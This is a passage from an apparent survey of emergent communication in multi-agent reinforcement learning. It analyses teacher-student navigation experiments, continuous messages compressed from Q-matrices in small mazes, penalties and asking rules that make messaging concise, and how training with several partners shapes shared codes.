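| No messages | 56% | 26% | 16% |
| Unstructured messages | 87% | 63% | 39% |
| Structured messages | 85% | 70% | 50% |
| One agent with the map | 89% | 70% | 52% |

Both channels helped greatly, and agents did about as badly with random messages as with none. The structured channel did better with three goals, although its two weights amount to a single free number. It also led in longer tasks, but the size of that lead is uncertain. For five goals, the main text gives 52% for the structured channel and the supplement gives 35%, compared with 26% for the unstructured one. With three goals and messages of four elements instead of two, the unstructured channel came within two percentage points of the structured one in the share of goals found. Part of its disadvantage may therefore come from the difficulty of learning to use very short messages.

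The student's first message was about the colour it was looking for. With the unstructured channel, a linear classifier identified the colour from the message in 69.7% of cases, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight colours. With the structured channel, the student sorted the colours into only two groups, one with red, white and black and one with the remaining five.

The teacher's reply described where the goal was from the student's point of view. The researchers divided the structured messages into three ranges, roughly meaning "behind you", "close in front of you" and "farther ahead". A classifier that knew the goal's relative position predicted the range in 89% of cases. For the unstructured channel, they instead used the message to predict which of four angular sectors the goal was in, and were right in 58% of cases. The two figures are not comparable, because the 89% shows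 that messages about the same position usually fall in the same range, while the 58% shows how well a message narrows down the position.

A further result suggests that the teacher's reply depended on the student's question. In episodes with two goals, the student's grouping of colours only sometimes identified the current goal. When it did, the teacher's message fitted that goal's position better (84%, compared with 76% when it did not).

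These messages describe where the goal is rather than telling the student what to do. Patel and colleagues checked whether the teacher's messages conveyed the best next action and found no strong sign that they did. The student stepped forward 63% of the time after "farther ahead" and 44% of the time after "behind you", a much weaker link between message and action than in BabyAI. Yet this teacher also sent messages at every step, and three ranges would have been enough for "left", "right" and "forward", so frequent messages are not sufficient to produce commands. One likely reason is that the student has a camera and a memory and can find its own way around furniture, so it only needs the position of the goal. Another is that training did not require the teacher to predict actions. The comparison with BabyAI cannot separate these two reasons, because the experiments differ in both respects.

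The student may seldom need the message translated as "close in front of you". When the researchers sent random messages whenever the goal was in view, performance did not change. When they placed a false goal in the building without changing the teacher's map, the share of goals found fell to 29%. They conclude that a student that can see the goal ignores the teacher. But most of the distinctions in the teacher's code concern goals within the student's field of view. "Close in front of you" matters only if something hides the goal, and the student announced that it had arrived less often after this message (0.3% of actions) than after "behind you" (0.8%). The translation correctly describes when the teacher sends the message but poorly predicts what the student does next.

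### What the teacher has to know about the student

The best next move depends on the goal, the walls, the student's position and the direction it is facing. A teacher that knows all of this and sends a message at every step can command each move. If it sends messages rarely, a command goes out of date after one move, so a rule or a destination is more useful. A student that can get around obstacles by itself may need only a direction or the goal's location.

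A teacher that cannot see the student, like Cope and McBurney's, cannot know whether "up" is the right move, so its messages have to be useful wherever the student is. When Patel and colleagues hid the student's position and heading from their teacher, the agents failed to learn anything useful. The researchers suspect that the location was too hard to work out from the student's camera images.

Words like "left" also need a shared point of view. Mul and colleagues' agents share one because both receive the same picture. In Patel and colleagues' experiment, a program crops the map around the student and rotates it to match the student's heading before the teacher's network receives it. This makes "behind you" easy to express and "in the north-east corner" very hard, so the design partly determines the form of these messages, as the bottleneck does in BabyAI.

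Steels and Loetzsch (2008), in *Perspective Alignment in Spatial Language*, show what happens without such help. Two robots watched an experimenter push a ball, and one described the movement to the other in words they had to invent. When both saw the scene through the same camera, they developed a working vocabulary. When each used its own camera, they could not learn the words from each other and generally failed to communicate. They succeeded once each robot could locate the other and calculate how the scene looked from the other's position. The task took less computation when they also had words to mark whose point of view applied.

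People run into the same problem. *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game* (2025) describes a player who hears "go right" and has to ask whose right the partner means. They agree on an answer, but on the next instruction the player switches to the partner's point of view and goes the wrong way. Kajić and colleagues' agents don't have this problem, because their student has no heading and "up" is the same direction from every cell.

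## Continuous messages compressed from a teacher's value estimates

In BabyAI, a message usually covered a single move. Wieczorek and colleagues' teacher sends one message for a whole maze. The message compresses everything the teacher has learned there into five real numbers instead of symbols. Because the researchers know where every wall and goal is, they can measure how strongly each of them affects the numbers.

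### One teacher for each maze

The mazes are four-by-four grids with a wall around the outside. An agent starts in the bottom left corner and moves right, up, left or down. It loses 0.1 reward for every action and a further 0.5 for hitting a wall, and gains 2 for reaching the goal.

The researchers trained on every maze with at most one wall cell inside it. The start cell cannot hold a wall or the goal, which leaves 15 cells. A maze with no inner wall therefore has 15 possible goal positions. With one inner wall, there are 15 positions for the wall and 14 for the goal, which gives 210 combinations and a total of 225 training tasks.

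The test tasks have two inner walls. Two walls fit into 15 cells in 105 ways, but four of these cut off a corner by blocking both its exits. Each of the remaining 101 mazes has 13 possible goals, so there are 1,313 test tasks.

Every task has its own teacher, a small neural network with 754 adjustable parameters. It receives the agent's column and row and estimates the Q-values of the four moves. It never receives the position of the wall or the goal, and it doesn't need to, because it faces only one maze and can store what it learns there in its parameters. The teacher learns by deep Q-learning, which adjusts the estimates until they satisfy the Bellman equation:

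*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R* + 0.99 maxₐ′ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′).

Here *R* is the immediate reward for taking action *a* in cell *s*, and *s*′ is the cell where the agent ends up. The value of a move is its immediate reward plus the slightly discounted value of the best move that can follow it. After each step, the program compares the two sides of the equation for every distinct move the teacher has tried. It counts the last 50 moves again to give recent experience more weight, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the mean squared difference.

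The goal cell has a value of 2. From a neighbouring cell, stepping onto the goal is worth 0.99 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.88. From two cells away, the best move is worth 0.99 × 1.88 − 0.1, or about 1.76. Each further step lowers the value by about 0.12, to 1.30 at six steps. If an agent next to the goal walks into a wall, it stays where it is and incurs both penalties, so the move is worth 0.99 × 1.88 − 0.6, or about 1.26.

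Once the teacher has learned the maze, its estimates for all 16 cells and four moves form a Q-matrix of 64 numbers. No agent can stand in the wall cell, so the researchers set its four entries to 0. The matrix contains much more than a route, since it gives the best move from every cell, including cells far from the shortest path, and how much worse the other moves are.

### From 64 numbers to five

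A sparse autoencoder compresses the Q-matrix into the message. Its encoder begins with two convolutional layers, each with ten filters. Each filter applies the same calculation to every two-by-two block of cells, so it can detect the same local pattern anywhere in the maze. Wieczorek and colleagues chose this design because neighbouring entries of the matrix belong to neighbouring cells. A final layer combines the results into five numbers, and the decoder reverses these steps to rebuild the matrix.

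If *Q* is the original matrix, *Q*′ the rebuilt one and *m* the message, the encoder and decoder learn to minimise

(1 − κ) ‖*Q*′ − *Q*‖₂ + κ ‖*m*‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error, the square root of the summed squared differences between the two matrices, which makes the message informative. The second term makes the message sparse. It is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the five numbers. Reducing any number's absolute value by 0.01 lowers this sum by 0.01, however small the number already is, so numbers that contribute little to the reconstruction can shrink all the way to zero. The weight κ sets the balance between the two terms.

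In an earlier version of the paper, Wieczorek and colleagues gave the second term as the ordinary length of the message, which favours short messages but not zeros in particular. Both versions report the same measurements of the message space, so the change probably corrects the formula rather than the experiment.

The researchers justify the sparsity term by citing the principle of least effort in language and the hypothesis that the brain represents things with few active neurons. They compare the five-number limit on messages to the limits that memory and the vocal tract place on speech. They did not search systematically for the best message length, but based on trial runs they expect the main findings to hold for other lengths.

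Neither constraint limits information the way a small set of symbols does. Distinguishing 225 tasks takes fewer than eight bits, and a single real number can carry more than that over a channel without noise, like this one. The encoder could also make all five numbers ten times smaller and the decoder could multiply them by ten again, which would lower the penalty without losing information. The five numbers mainly restrict the form of the code, because the networks have to learn to write and read it.

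Five numbers would be enough for a code that is easy to read. Four could give the column and row of the wall and of the goal, and the fifth could indicate whether there is a wall. But the training doesn't reward the encoder for giving each number its own meaning.

A single student handles all the tasks. Its network is the same as a teacher's except for five extra inputs that carry the message, so it receives its column, its row and the message. Because it sees neither the wall nor the goal, all 225 tasks would look the same at the start without a message. In the basic version, the encoder is fully trained before the student begins to learn. In another version, the encoder's training also takes the student's success into account.

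### Clusters of walls, with the goals in order

The researchers used principal component analysis to plot the messages from the basic version along the two directions in which they varied most, and coloured them by wall position and by goal position. The messages formed one group for each wall position, with little overlap between groups. Within each group, they were ordered by goal position.

The plots fit the variance shares given earlier, 0.875 for wall position and 0.133 for goal position. Although the goal's share is small, a given goal must shift the message in much the same direction in every maze. The total spread, measured in summed squared distances, is 23.06, of which only 2.88 lies within the wall groups. If a goal shifted the message in unrelated directions in different wall groups, the shifts would largely cancel out when we average the messages for that goal over all the mazes,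 and the goal would account for a spread of only about 0.3. It accounts for 3.07, about as much as the whole spread within the wall groups. It can be slightly more because a goal never shares a cell with the wall, so each goal is missing from one wall group.

A message is thus roughly the sum of a part for the wall and a part for the goal. This makes the code structured and even loosely compositional, although the two parts may be spread over the same five numbers. The F-test for goals obscures this regularity because it treats differences between walls as noise. These figures come from one trained encoder, so they don't show how much the pattern varies between training runs.

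### Why the walls come first

Wieczorek and colleagues explain the order by the training objective. The encoder has to rebuild the Q-matrix from a sparse message, and it does so most economically by first identifying the maze and then the goal, whether or not this helps the student. The teachers' matrices, which they also analysed, already show the same imbalance before any compression:

| | Share of spread between wall positions | Share of spread between goal positions |
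|---|---|---|
| Teachers' Q-matrices | 0.774 | 0.253 |
| Messages | 0.875 | 0.133 |

The encoder therefore exaggerated a difference that was already in its input. Much of that difference comes from the zeros in the wall cells. Q-values in ordinary cells are typically about 1.5, so moving the wall to another cell changes eight entries by about 1.5 each. If the decoder puts the wall in the wrong cell, the reconstruction error is about √(8 × 1.5²), or 4.2. Misplacing the goal by one cell affects nearly the whole matrix but changes most entries by only about 0.12, and the total error is between 1 and 2. An encoder that can't preserve everything can therefore reduce its error more by preserving the wall's position.

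A rough calculation suggests that the zeros explain most of the imbalance. The 15 possible wall cells have 60 entries in the matrix. Each entry is 0 for one wall position and about 1.5 for the other 14, and each wall position has 14 tasks. The zeros alone should therefore produce a spread between wall positions of 60 × 14 × (14/15) × 1.5², or about 1,760, which is roughly nine-tenths of the measured spread of 1,895.

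The student has no use for these entries, because it can never stand in a wall cell. It needs to know that walking into the wall from a neighbouring cell lowers its reward and that some routes require a detour, but these effects make up only a small part of the difference between the matrices. If the researchers had filled the wall cells with typical values instead of zeros, wall position would probably have dominated the messages much less. The messages are organised first by walls and then by goals, but this is little evidence of which matters more for navigation.

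The clear grouping did not appear with an autoencoder that had only linear layers, or with singular value decomposition, a standard linear compression method. The zeros may explain this too. Each wall position sets a different part of the matrix to zero, so the 15 positions produce 15 largely unrelated patterns. A linear decoder can only add up fixed patterns, one for each of the five numbers in the message, and five are too few to reproduce all 15. A non-linear decoder can produce a very different matrix for each region of the message space, so the encoder can give each wall position its own region.

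### In what sense the code is emergent

Wieczorek and colleagues write that their language "evolves naturally from the task and the lower-dimensional encoding", with no predetermined vocabulary. Nobody chose which five numbers should stand for which maze, but the code is still partly arbitrary. Reordering the five numbers or reversing the sign of any of them leaves both terms of the training objective unchanged, provided the decoder makes the same change. Each code therefore has 5! × 2⁵ = 3,840 equally good versions, including the original.

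In the basic version, the agents don't have to agree on a code. The 225 teachers learn their mazes separately and never choose a message. A single, separate encoder translates all their Q-matrices, so they share a code by design. The student then learns this finished code. By contrast, the agents in *From Grunts to Lexicons* learn to act and communicate at the same time, both from scratch.

*Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication* (2021) distinguishes between agents reaching a common language by consensus, which may take many generations of trial and error, and basing it on learned representations of the world they observe. The paper uses the second approach. In its grid environments, each agent receives an image, and an autoencoder turns features of that image into a message that the agent broadcasts. The other agents learn to respond to these messages. The paper reports that this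 worked better than its baselines on several tasks.

Wieczorek and colleagues' basic code is of this second kind, except that it compresses what a teacher has learned about acting instead of what the teacher currently observes. The code is emergent in that training produced the mapping from mazes to messages. It isn't a convention in Lewis's sense, because it doesn't solve a coordination problem between the agents. Its clusters therefore show how a network compresses Q-matrices, but not what information agents would select to send each other.

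The researchers acknowledge that encoding Q-matrices biased the messages towards features of the task, and that one-way communication does not reflect how natural language emerges. They added feedback from the student partly because of the second limitation.

### Why numbers instead of symbols

Most research on emergent communication uses discrete symbols. Wieczorek and colleagues chose real numbers so that they could compare messages with processes in the brain and features of the physical world, both of which vary continuously. They also point to animals such as the honeybee, which performs a waggle dance after finding food. The angle of the bee's run indicates the direction of the food, and the duration of the run indicates the distance. The dance conveys a position in a continuous landscape in a short message, without a separate signal for every place.

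Continuous messages can also help the student handle new tasks. The student cannot interpret a discrete symbol it has never received, but a new set of five numbers may lie between familiar ones, and the student can respond with something between the familiar behaviours. The researchers rely on this interpolation to generalise, and it requires neighbouring messages to have related meanings. A continuous channel makes this possible but does not guarantee it. In the basic code, interpolation makes sense between goals in the same maze, because their messages are in order. It is riskier between two wall groups, because a message halfway between them may not describe a wall halfway between the two cells, or any maze at all. In practice, the code works like a set of wall labels, each with its own continuous scale for goals.

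The bee's dance is also easier to read than these messages. Its angle and duration each have their own meaning, so an observer who has learned to read them can interpret a dance about a new place. The plots of the maze messages show which tasks have similar messages, but not what any of the five numbers means. An observer can't list the messages in a dictionary either, because slightly different Q-matrices produce slightly different numbers.

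The largest sacrifice in this design is that messages have no sequential structure. The student receives all five numbers at once and keeps the same message for the whole task, so the code has no words or word order. Wieczorek and colleagues note that their model has no predefined syntax or grammar and that they did not combine messages into sequences. They plan to do so in later work, with messages for a series of tasks.

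Linguists would regard this as a substantial gap. Kirby and Tamariz describe combinatorial structure, the building of signals from reusable parts, as a basic design feature of language. They also note that some emerging sign languages lack it, so a communication system can be a language without it. They suggest that this structure results from learning biases as a language passes from one learner to the next. The basic maze code is never passed on this way, because one encoder produces it and the student only has to understand it.

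## What changes when the student's success shapes the messages

The encoder in the basic version learns only to rebuild Q-matrices, so its messages describe wall cells that no student can enter. Wieczorek and colleagues trained a second version, in which the encoder learns partly from how well the student does with its messages. The mazes, the teachers and the message length of five numbers stay the same, so comparing the two codes shows what the feedback changes.

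### Putting the student's success into the loss

The new training objective adds a third term to the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty:

(1 − κ) ‖*Q*′ − *Q*‖₂ + κ ‖*m*‖₁ + ζ *L*, where

*L* = (1 − γ)(1 − *P*)⁴ + γ ‖*Q*ₛ‖₂ / √64.

*P* is the probability that a student with message *m* has reached the goal after the number of steps in the shortest path. *Q*ₛ is the table of 64 numbers that the student's network produces, one for each move in each cell. The second term of *L* is a mild penalty that stops these numbers from growing without limit. In the main experiments, ζ is 5 and γ is 0.002.

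The training program calculates *P* exactly instead of letting the student walk. The student's network produces four numbers for each cell, which a softmax turns into probabilities for the four moves. These probabilities and the positions of the walls determine the chance of going from any cell to any other in one step. Repeating the calculation for each step gives *P*.

A single wrong move makes the student miss the deadline. If the shortest path has six moves and the student gets each one right with probability 0.9, *P* is only 0.53. Raising 1 − *P* to the fourth power makes training concentrate on the tasks that the student fails. If a student always solves one task and never solves another, the average of 1 − *P* is 0.5, the same as if it solved both half the time. With the fourth power, the average is still 0.5 in the first case but only 0.06 in the second. The researchers chose this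 exponent so that training would not settle on a code that solves most tasks perfectly and a few not at all.

Every step of this calculation is differentiable, so the gradient runs back from *P* through the student's network to the message and into the encoder, and the program adjusts both networks together. The decoder still learns only from the reconstruction error, and the teachers, which finished learning earlier, do not change. Wieczorek and colleagues write that their method trains the agents separately, without shared gradients. That is true of the teachers and the student, but the encoder learns from the student's gradient, much as the teacher does in DIAL.

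This gradient is also far more informative than a reward. The program has the locations of the walls and the goal, so it can compute how each of the five numbers should change to make the shortest path more likely.

### From clusters to gradients

With feedback, the clusters for different wall positions disappeared. When the researchers coloured the messages by wall or by goal, the colours now changed gradually across the plot. When they coloured them by the student's preferred first move, the plot split clearly into "right" and "up". Within one maze, a single direction accounted for more than 80% of the spread, and the messages roughly reproduced the layout of the goals. The new pattern also appeared with a linear autoencoder and with other plotting methods.

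The split between "right" and "up" follows from the mazes. The student starts in the bottom left corner, and in 219 of the 225 training tasks it can take a shortest path using only these two moves. In the other six, the goal is in the bottom row or left column, and a wall stands between it and the start. So the student mostly has to decide when to go right and when to go up. Its small network (804 parameters) tends to respond similarly to similar messages. If tasks with similar routes have similar messages, the network has less to learn than if it needs a separate response for each wall cluster.

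Wieczorek and colleagues conclude that the messages now convey a policy (where to go) rather than the layout of the maze. The coloured plot supports this only in part, because the first move depends heavily on the goal. A student usually starts right for goals on the right, so messages that encoded only goal positions would also produce a split. A better test would keep the goal in the far corner and put the wall either directly above the start or directly to its right, so that the two tasks require different first moves. If the messages encode policies, they should differ clearly between these tasks, and the difference should resemble the one between goals on the right and goals at the top.

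### Walls still account for more than goals

The researchers also write that feedback made the code prioritise the goal "instead of the maze configuration". Their measurements show a shift in that direction but not a reversal:

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Total spread of the messages | 23.06 | 58.13 |
| Share between wall positions | 0.875 | 0.655 |
| Share between goal positions | 0.133 | 0.342 |

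The goal's share more than doubled, and its effect is now far above the threshold for significance (*F* = 7.24, critical value 1.74). But wall position still accounts for almost twice as much of the spread as the goal does, and the spread between wall positions grew from 20.18 to 38.07. The figures with feedback also come from a single trained code.

The student needs information about the wall much less often than these shares suggest. Suppose it knows only the goal and always takes the same shortest route there. The route to a goal *d* steps away passes through *d* − 1 cells before the goal, and the wall blocks it only if it is in one of those cells. Across all goals, this happens in 33 of the 225 training tasks, so the student could solve the other 192 (85%) by a shortest path without knowing anything about the wall.

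The walls' lead probably comes from the reconstruction error, which is still part of the objective and rewards the encoder for showing the decoder where the zeros belong. The shares also support this explanation. They add up to 0.997, and even allowing for their slight overlap, at least nine-tenths of the spread fits a sum of one part for the wall and one for the goal. Moving the wall therefore shifts the message in much the same way whatever the goal. If the messages included walls only because they block routes, a wall would mainly change the message for goals behind it. The uniform shift suggests that the messages encode the wall's position itself. Walls next to the start are an exception, since they dictate the first move for almost every goal and so could shift the message for all of them just by blocking routes.

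### Larger messages and steeper slopes

Feedback also lowered the reconstruction error but raised the sparsity penalty. Wieczorek and colleagues suggest that features useful to the student may also help the decoder. A simpler explanation is that the numbers in the messages became larger. The sparsity penalty pushes all five numbers towards zero, which makes different tasks harder to tell apart. The student needs distinct messages to act on, so its feedback pushes them apart again, which also helps the decoder. Training a code without feedback but with a weaker sparsity penalty would show whether larger numbers alone are enough to lower the error.

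The change in size also affects the comparison of topographic similarity. The researchers sorted all 25,200 pairs of tasks by how much the tasks differed, divided them into 20 equal groups and fitted a line to the average distance between messages in each group. They did this for two measures of task difference, the distance between Q-matrices and a spatial distance. The slopes were positive for both codes and steeper with feedback, which they interpret as greater topographic similarity and therefore greater compositionality.

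However, such slopes are comparable only between codes on the same scale, and the researchers did not adjust for the difference in scale. The typical distance between two messages, estimated from the total spread, rose from about 0.47 to 0.75, which alone would make the slope 59% steeper. A steeper slope is therefore evidence of more structure only if the increase is larger than this. Averaging within groups also hides how far individual pairs fall from the line.

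There is some reason to expect a real improvement for the spatial distance, because it weights a shift of the goal four times as heavily as an equal shift of the wall, and feedback increased the goal's share of the spread. The case is weaker for the distance between Q-matrices. Walls account for 0.774 of the spread of the Q-matrices, which is about 0.10 less than their share in the code without feedback and about 0.12 more than their share in the code with feedback.

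The entropy comparison does not have this problem, because the researchers first scaled all messages to the same range. Entropy was highest for the teachers' Q-matrices, lower for the messages and lowest for the student's outputs. Messages had higher entropy with feedback than without, and the researchers infer that feedback preserves more information. But this entropy depends on how evenly the messages fill the squares of a grid. Tightly clustered messages often share a square, so replacing clusters with a gradient raises the entropy. A student that receives the exact numbers can still tell clustered messages apart in principle, though this may be difficult for a small network.

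In a further test, the researchers removed the reconstruction error and trained the encoder only on sparsity and the student's success. The entropy of the messages fell sharply, to about that of the student's outputs. The encoder seems to have dropped much of the information the student did not need. These messages would be the best place to check whether goals take priority over walls, since nothing in the training rewards the encoder for marking wall cells. However, the main analysis gives only their entropy.

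### Unseen goals and new mazes

To test what the student had learned, the researchers allowed it at most twice as many steps as the shortest path. They compared it with a "misinformed" student, which received the message for a random task, and with two random walkers, one of which never walked into walls. The misinformed student did slightly better than the walkers, probably because almost every message makes the student start with "up" or "right", the two first moves that don't hit the outer wall.

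The researchers trained codes on seven sets of goals and repeated each training five times. One set contained all the goals, two were the opposite colours of a checkerboard, and the other four covered the left, right, bottom or top half of the maze. On goals it had trained on, the student did significantly better than both the misinformed student and the wall-avoiding walker with all seven sets. This was true in familiar mazes and in new ones with two walls. Results for unseen goals depended on the training set:

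| Goals used in training | Unseen goals in familiar mazes: significantly better than | Unseen goals in new mazes: significantly better than |
|---|---|---|
| Either checkerboard | both | both |
| Left half | neither | neither |
| Right half | misinformed student | misinformed student |
| Bottom half | misinformed student | misinformed student |
| Top half | misinformed student | both |

Wieczorek and colleagues attribute this to interpolation between familiar messages. On a checkerboard, every neighbour of an unseen goal is a goal the student knows, except the start cell. After training on the left half, the student must extrapolate to goals up to two columns away.

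The student also isn't trained to move around the right half in that case, because the loss depends only on cells on a shortest path to a training goal, and none of these paths enters the right half. The failure could mean that the student decoded the message incorrectly, that it never learned to move there, or both. Training the encoder on half the goals and the student on all of them would separate these explanations.

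The checkerboard result may also overstate how well the student interprets messages about unseen goals. A student that mistakes an unseen goal for a known one just beyond it may pass through the right cell on the way, which counts as success. The comparison with the misinformed student shows that the message helps, but not that the student can infer the goal's exact location from it.

The walls in a new maze don't always get in the student's way. By the same count as before, a student that knew the goal but ignored the walls could solve more than 70% of the two-wall tasks by a shortest path. So success with known goals in new mazes is good evidence that the message conveys the goal, but weak evidence that the code can describe an unfamiliar arrangement of walls. Looking only at tasks where a wall blocks the student's usual route would test that.

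### Teaching the finished code to new students

When an encoder and a student learn together, the code may come to suit that student. The researchers therefore froze the trained encoders and taught their codes to new students, who learned to read the messages but could not influence them.

New students did well with both codes on many tasks. After checkerboard training, they did significantly better than both comparisons on unseen goals, even with the code trained without feedback. So a continuous code and well-spread training goals are enough for generalising between neighbouring goals, without student feedback. But students did better with the feedback code in every scenario, and after training on the right half, this code also helped them do better than both comparisons on unseen goals.

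This shows that one student's feedback can also help new students learn the code more successfully. The test was milder than pairing agents from different runs without further training, which ruined communication between the aircraft and the ground vehicle. Each new student could practise with the code, and its network had the same design as the original student's. The result does not show that a very different student would benefit.

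### Sending the student's own values back

In the last experiment, the student also supplies the content of the messages. It receives a teacher's message and produces its own table of 64 numbers for the maze. The unchanged encoder compresses this table into a new message, which the same student then uses to try to solve the task. The researchers compare this to the children's game of telephone, in which a whispered message changes as it passes from player to player.

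The new messages were mainly about goals, with goal position accounting for 0.776 of their spread. Wall position accounted for only 0.033, which was not significant. This suggests that the student makes little use of the wall label in the teacher's messages. It does not ignore walls completely, because messages for the same goal still vary with the wall, and this variation makes up 22% of the spread. Most of it disappears when we average over goals, so the effect of a wall depends on where the goal is. We would expect this if the student mainly responds to walls that are in its way.

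Part of the change has a simpler cause. Walls were so prominent because the teachers' tables have zeros in the wall cell, but the student's network produces ordinary numbers there.

The student's numbers are also not really Q-values, because they have to produce probabilities. To choose one move 90% of the time, the student must give it a number about 3.3 higher than the other three. In the tables the encoder learned from, the best move is usually worth only a few tenths more than the others, so the encoder receives tables unlike any it was trained on. The spread of the resulting messages was about 1,640, compared with 58 for the teachers' messages, so typical distances were about five times as large. The student had never learned to read messages like these. Some of the loss may therefore come from this mismatch between tables rather than from the gradual erosion that the comparison with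 the game of telephone suggests.

The student solved fewer tasks with these messages and lost most of its ability to find unseen goals, even after checkerboard training. The researchers trained 25 codes for this experiment and excluded about 30% from the main analysis. With the excluded codes, the student did worse on the training tasks when given the correct message than when given a random one, or did worse than a random walker. The researchers compare this exclusion to natural selection, in which inefficient languages die out.

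The researchers also report the results for all the codes. They say that the student's performance falls but that it stays ahead wherever it was ahead before. Many of these leads are no longer statistically significant, however. The table counts the training sets for which the student did significantly better than each comparison:

| | Better than misinformed student: selected codes | Better than misinformed student: all codes | Better than wall-avoiding walker: selected codes | Better than wall-avoiding walker: all codes |
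|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known goals, familiar mazes | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Known goals, new mazes | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Unseen goals, familiar mazes | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Unseen goals, new mazes | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The selection rule guarantees part of the result in the first row, because it keeps only codes that let the student outperform the misinformed student on these same tasks. Even with the selected codes, a student trained on all the goals did not significantly outperform the wall-avoiding walker in familiar mazes. The student's tables retain some information about the goal, but an encoder trained only on teachers' tables does not reliably turn that information into messages the student can use.

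## Training conditions that make messages concise, shared and compositional

In Wieczorek and colleagues' work, student feedback changed what the messages were about, but training didn't penalize sending them, and the encoder learned them with a single student. People put time and effort into speaking, talk with many partners, and pass their language on to children who have to learn it from scratch. Researchers have added similar conditions to training to see whether codes become shorter, more widely understood or more regular.

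### A price on messages

A teacher agent has no incentive to be brief if sending messages has no downside. *Over-communicate no more* (Kalinowska, Davoodi and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways to discourage messaging. In the main maze, the student passes two junctions on its way to a goal in one of four corners, nine steps from the start. Two other mazes have 5 and 32 possible goals. The teacher sees the whole maze, including the student, and has five symbols, one of which counts as silence. The student receives the teacher's symbol and, in some versions, also sees the three cells in front of it. Some students have a memory. Both agents learn by Q-learning and receive a reward of 1 if the student reaches the goal within 100 steps.

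The researchers trained pairs under three rules:

- **Free messages:** the teacher sends a symbol at every step at no cost.
- **Penalty:** every symbol except silence costs the teacher a fixed 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1, or an amount that starts at zero and rises during training.
- **Asking:** the student receives a message only if it gives up a move and stands still for one step.

They measured conciseness with a sparsity score. If *m*ᵢ is the number of messages other than silence in episode *i*, then over *n* episodes

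sparsity = −(1/*n*) Σᵢ log *m*ᵢ.

The score is the negative natural logarithm of the number of messages per episode. One message gives 0, two give −0.69 and nine give −2.2, so a higher score means fewer messages. Cutting messages from eight to four raises the score as much as cutting them from two to one. The score doesn't measure whether the student arrives, so it is useful only alongside the success rate.

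The number of messages a student needs depends on what it can see and remember. A student with no view and no memory needs a message at each of the nine steps. A student that can see the corridor needs one only at each of the two junctions. A student with a memory needs only one message, because four symbols are enough to identify four goals.

When there was no penalty for sending messages, the pairs solved the main maze but sent a message at every step. Some symbols also changed meaning with the surroundings. For example, when the student could see ahead, the same symbol could mean "up" in a corridor and "right" at a junction.

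Fixed penalties made messages rarer, but few pairs learned to solve the task reliably. At the start of training, no code exists, so a message always incurs the penalty and brings no benefit. The teacher therefore learns to stop sending messages before the student has learned to use them. The penalty can also be large compared with the reward, since nine messages at 0.1 each add up to 0.9.

The rising penalty avoided this problem, and pairs learned about as reliably as they did without a penalty. However, they still sent almost as many messages, probably because the student had learned to rely on one at every step. If the teacher left one out, the student would go wrong, and the teacher would learn to send it again.

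Letting students ask for messages worked best. Students without a memory asked about 2.06 times per episode if they could see ahead and 9.76 times if they could not, close to the respective minimums of two and nine. In all three mazes, these pairs learned to reach the goal reliably with the fewest messages, although they took slightly longer routes in some mazes.

The student loses more reward by asking as it improves. Each step of delay multiplies the later reward by 0.99, so a question lowers the student's expected reward by about 1%. That loss is almost zero while the student rarely finds the goal, and it approaches 0.01 once the student nearly always does. The student also practises moving without messages from the beginning, so it can learn where it doesn't need them.

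The two conditions differ in who decides when to communicate, as well as in the form of the cost. The student decides under this rule, while the teacher decides under a penalty. The cost under this rule is also small, but its size alone probably does not explain the result, since the lowest fixed penalty was about as small.

Students with a memory could have asked once at the start, but they still asked mainly at the junctions. Kalinowska and colleagues suggest that agents learn more easily from information they can use immediately. In a separate test, the teacher could send only one message, at the start. The message had one to three symbols and stayed in view. Students that could not see ahead failed. When students could see ahead, even the best teacher-student pair with a single symbol needed at least 12 steps, because its symbols distinguished the first turn but not the second. With three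 symbols, the best pair found a separate message for each goal, but learning was slow.

Penalizing messages made them concise and tied them to decisions. This should help an observer interpret them, since a message that arrives when an agent is at a junction is probably about which way to turn. Kalinowska and colleagues did not score the structure of the codes, so their results do not show whether the messages also became more regular.

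### More than one partner

A pair of agents can also develop a code that works only between them. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues' foraging experiments, which also appeared as *From Grunts to Lexicons*, show how extreme this can be and how to prevent it. Two agents must together pick up the more valuable of two items. Each sees only the three-by-three squares around it, cannot see the other agent, and sends a symbol at every step. The agents learn from reward alone and share no parameters or gradients.

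The researchers compared agents that trained only with each other, agents that also trained with copies of themselves, and groups of three. Language similarity measures how closely two agents' symbol sequences match in the same situation, with 1 meaning the sequences are identical.

| Training | Language similarity | Success with another agent | Success with a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, only with each other | 0.22 | 98.7% | 6.5% |
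| Two agents, also with copies of themselves | 0.60 | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Three agents, only with each other | 0.53 | 97.7% | 94.4% |

A pair can use two one-way codes because neither agent receives its own messages. Training an agent with copies of itself removes this possibility directly, and adding a third agent removes it indirectly. The third agent must understand both of the others, and its input doesn't identify its current partner, so its task is easier if they use the same symbols. The same applies to every other pair in the group. The similarity between the agents' codes still stays well below 1, so some differences remain.

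Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues support this explanation with a theorem, but its main assumption is that success falls as a partner's code becomes less similar to the code an agent already understands. The theorem implies that if two agents both succeed with a third, their codes must be at least as similar as that success requires, but it does not specify how similar that is.

An experiment with 15 agents in a ring, each trained only with its two neighbours, further supports this argument. When the agents also trained with copies of themselves, message similarity and success declined gradually with distance around the ring. Without this self-training, an agent's messages could resemble those of an agent it had never trained with more than those of its own partner. This is expected because each agent has to understand both its neighbours, so those two should develop similar codes even though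 they never train together.

It is less clear whether more partners also make a code more regular. Among agents that trained only with others, topographic similarity rose from groups of two and levelled off at about six. Among agents that also trained with copies of themselves, it rose more steadily and levelled off at 12 to 15, but the highest score came from a group of two. The researchers caution that this code may be overfitted to one fixed partner and not work with more varied ones. Still, the result shows that agents can develop a comparatively regular code without a large population.

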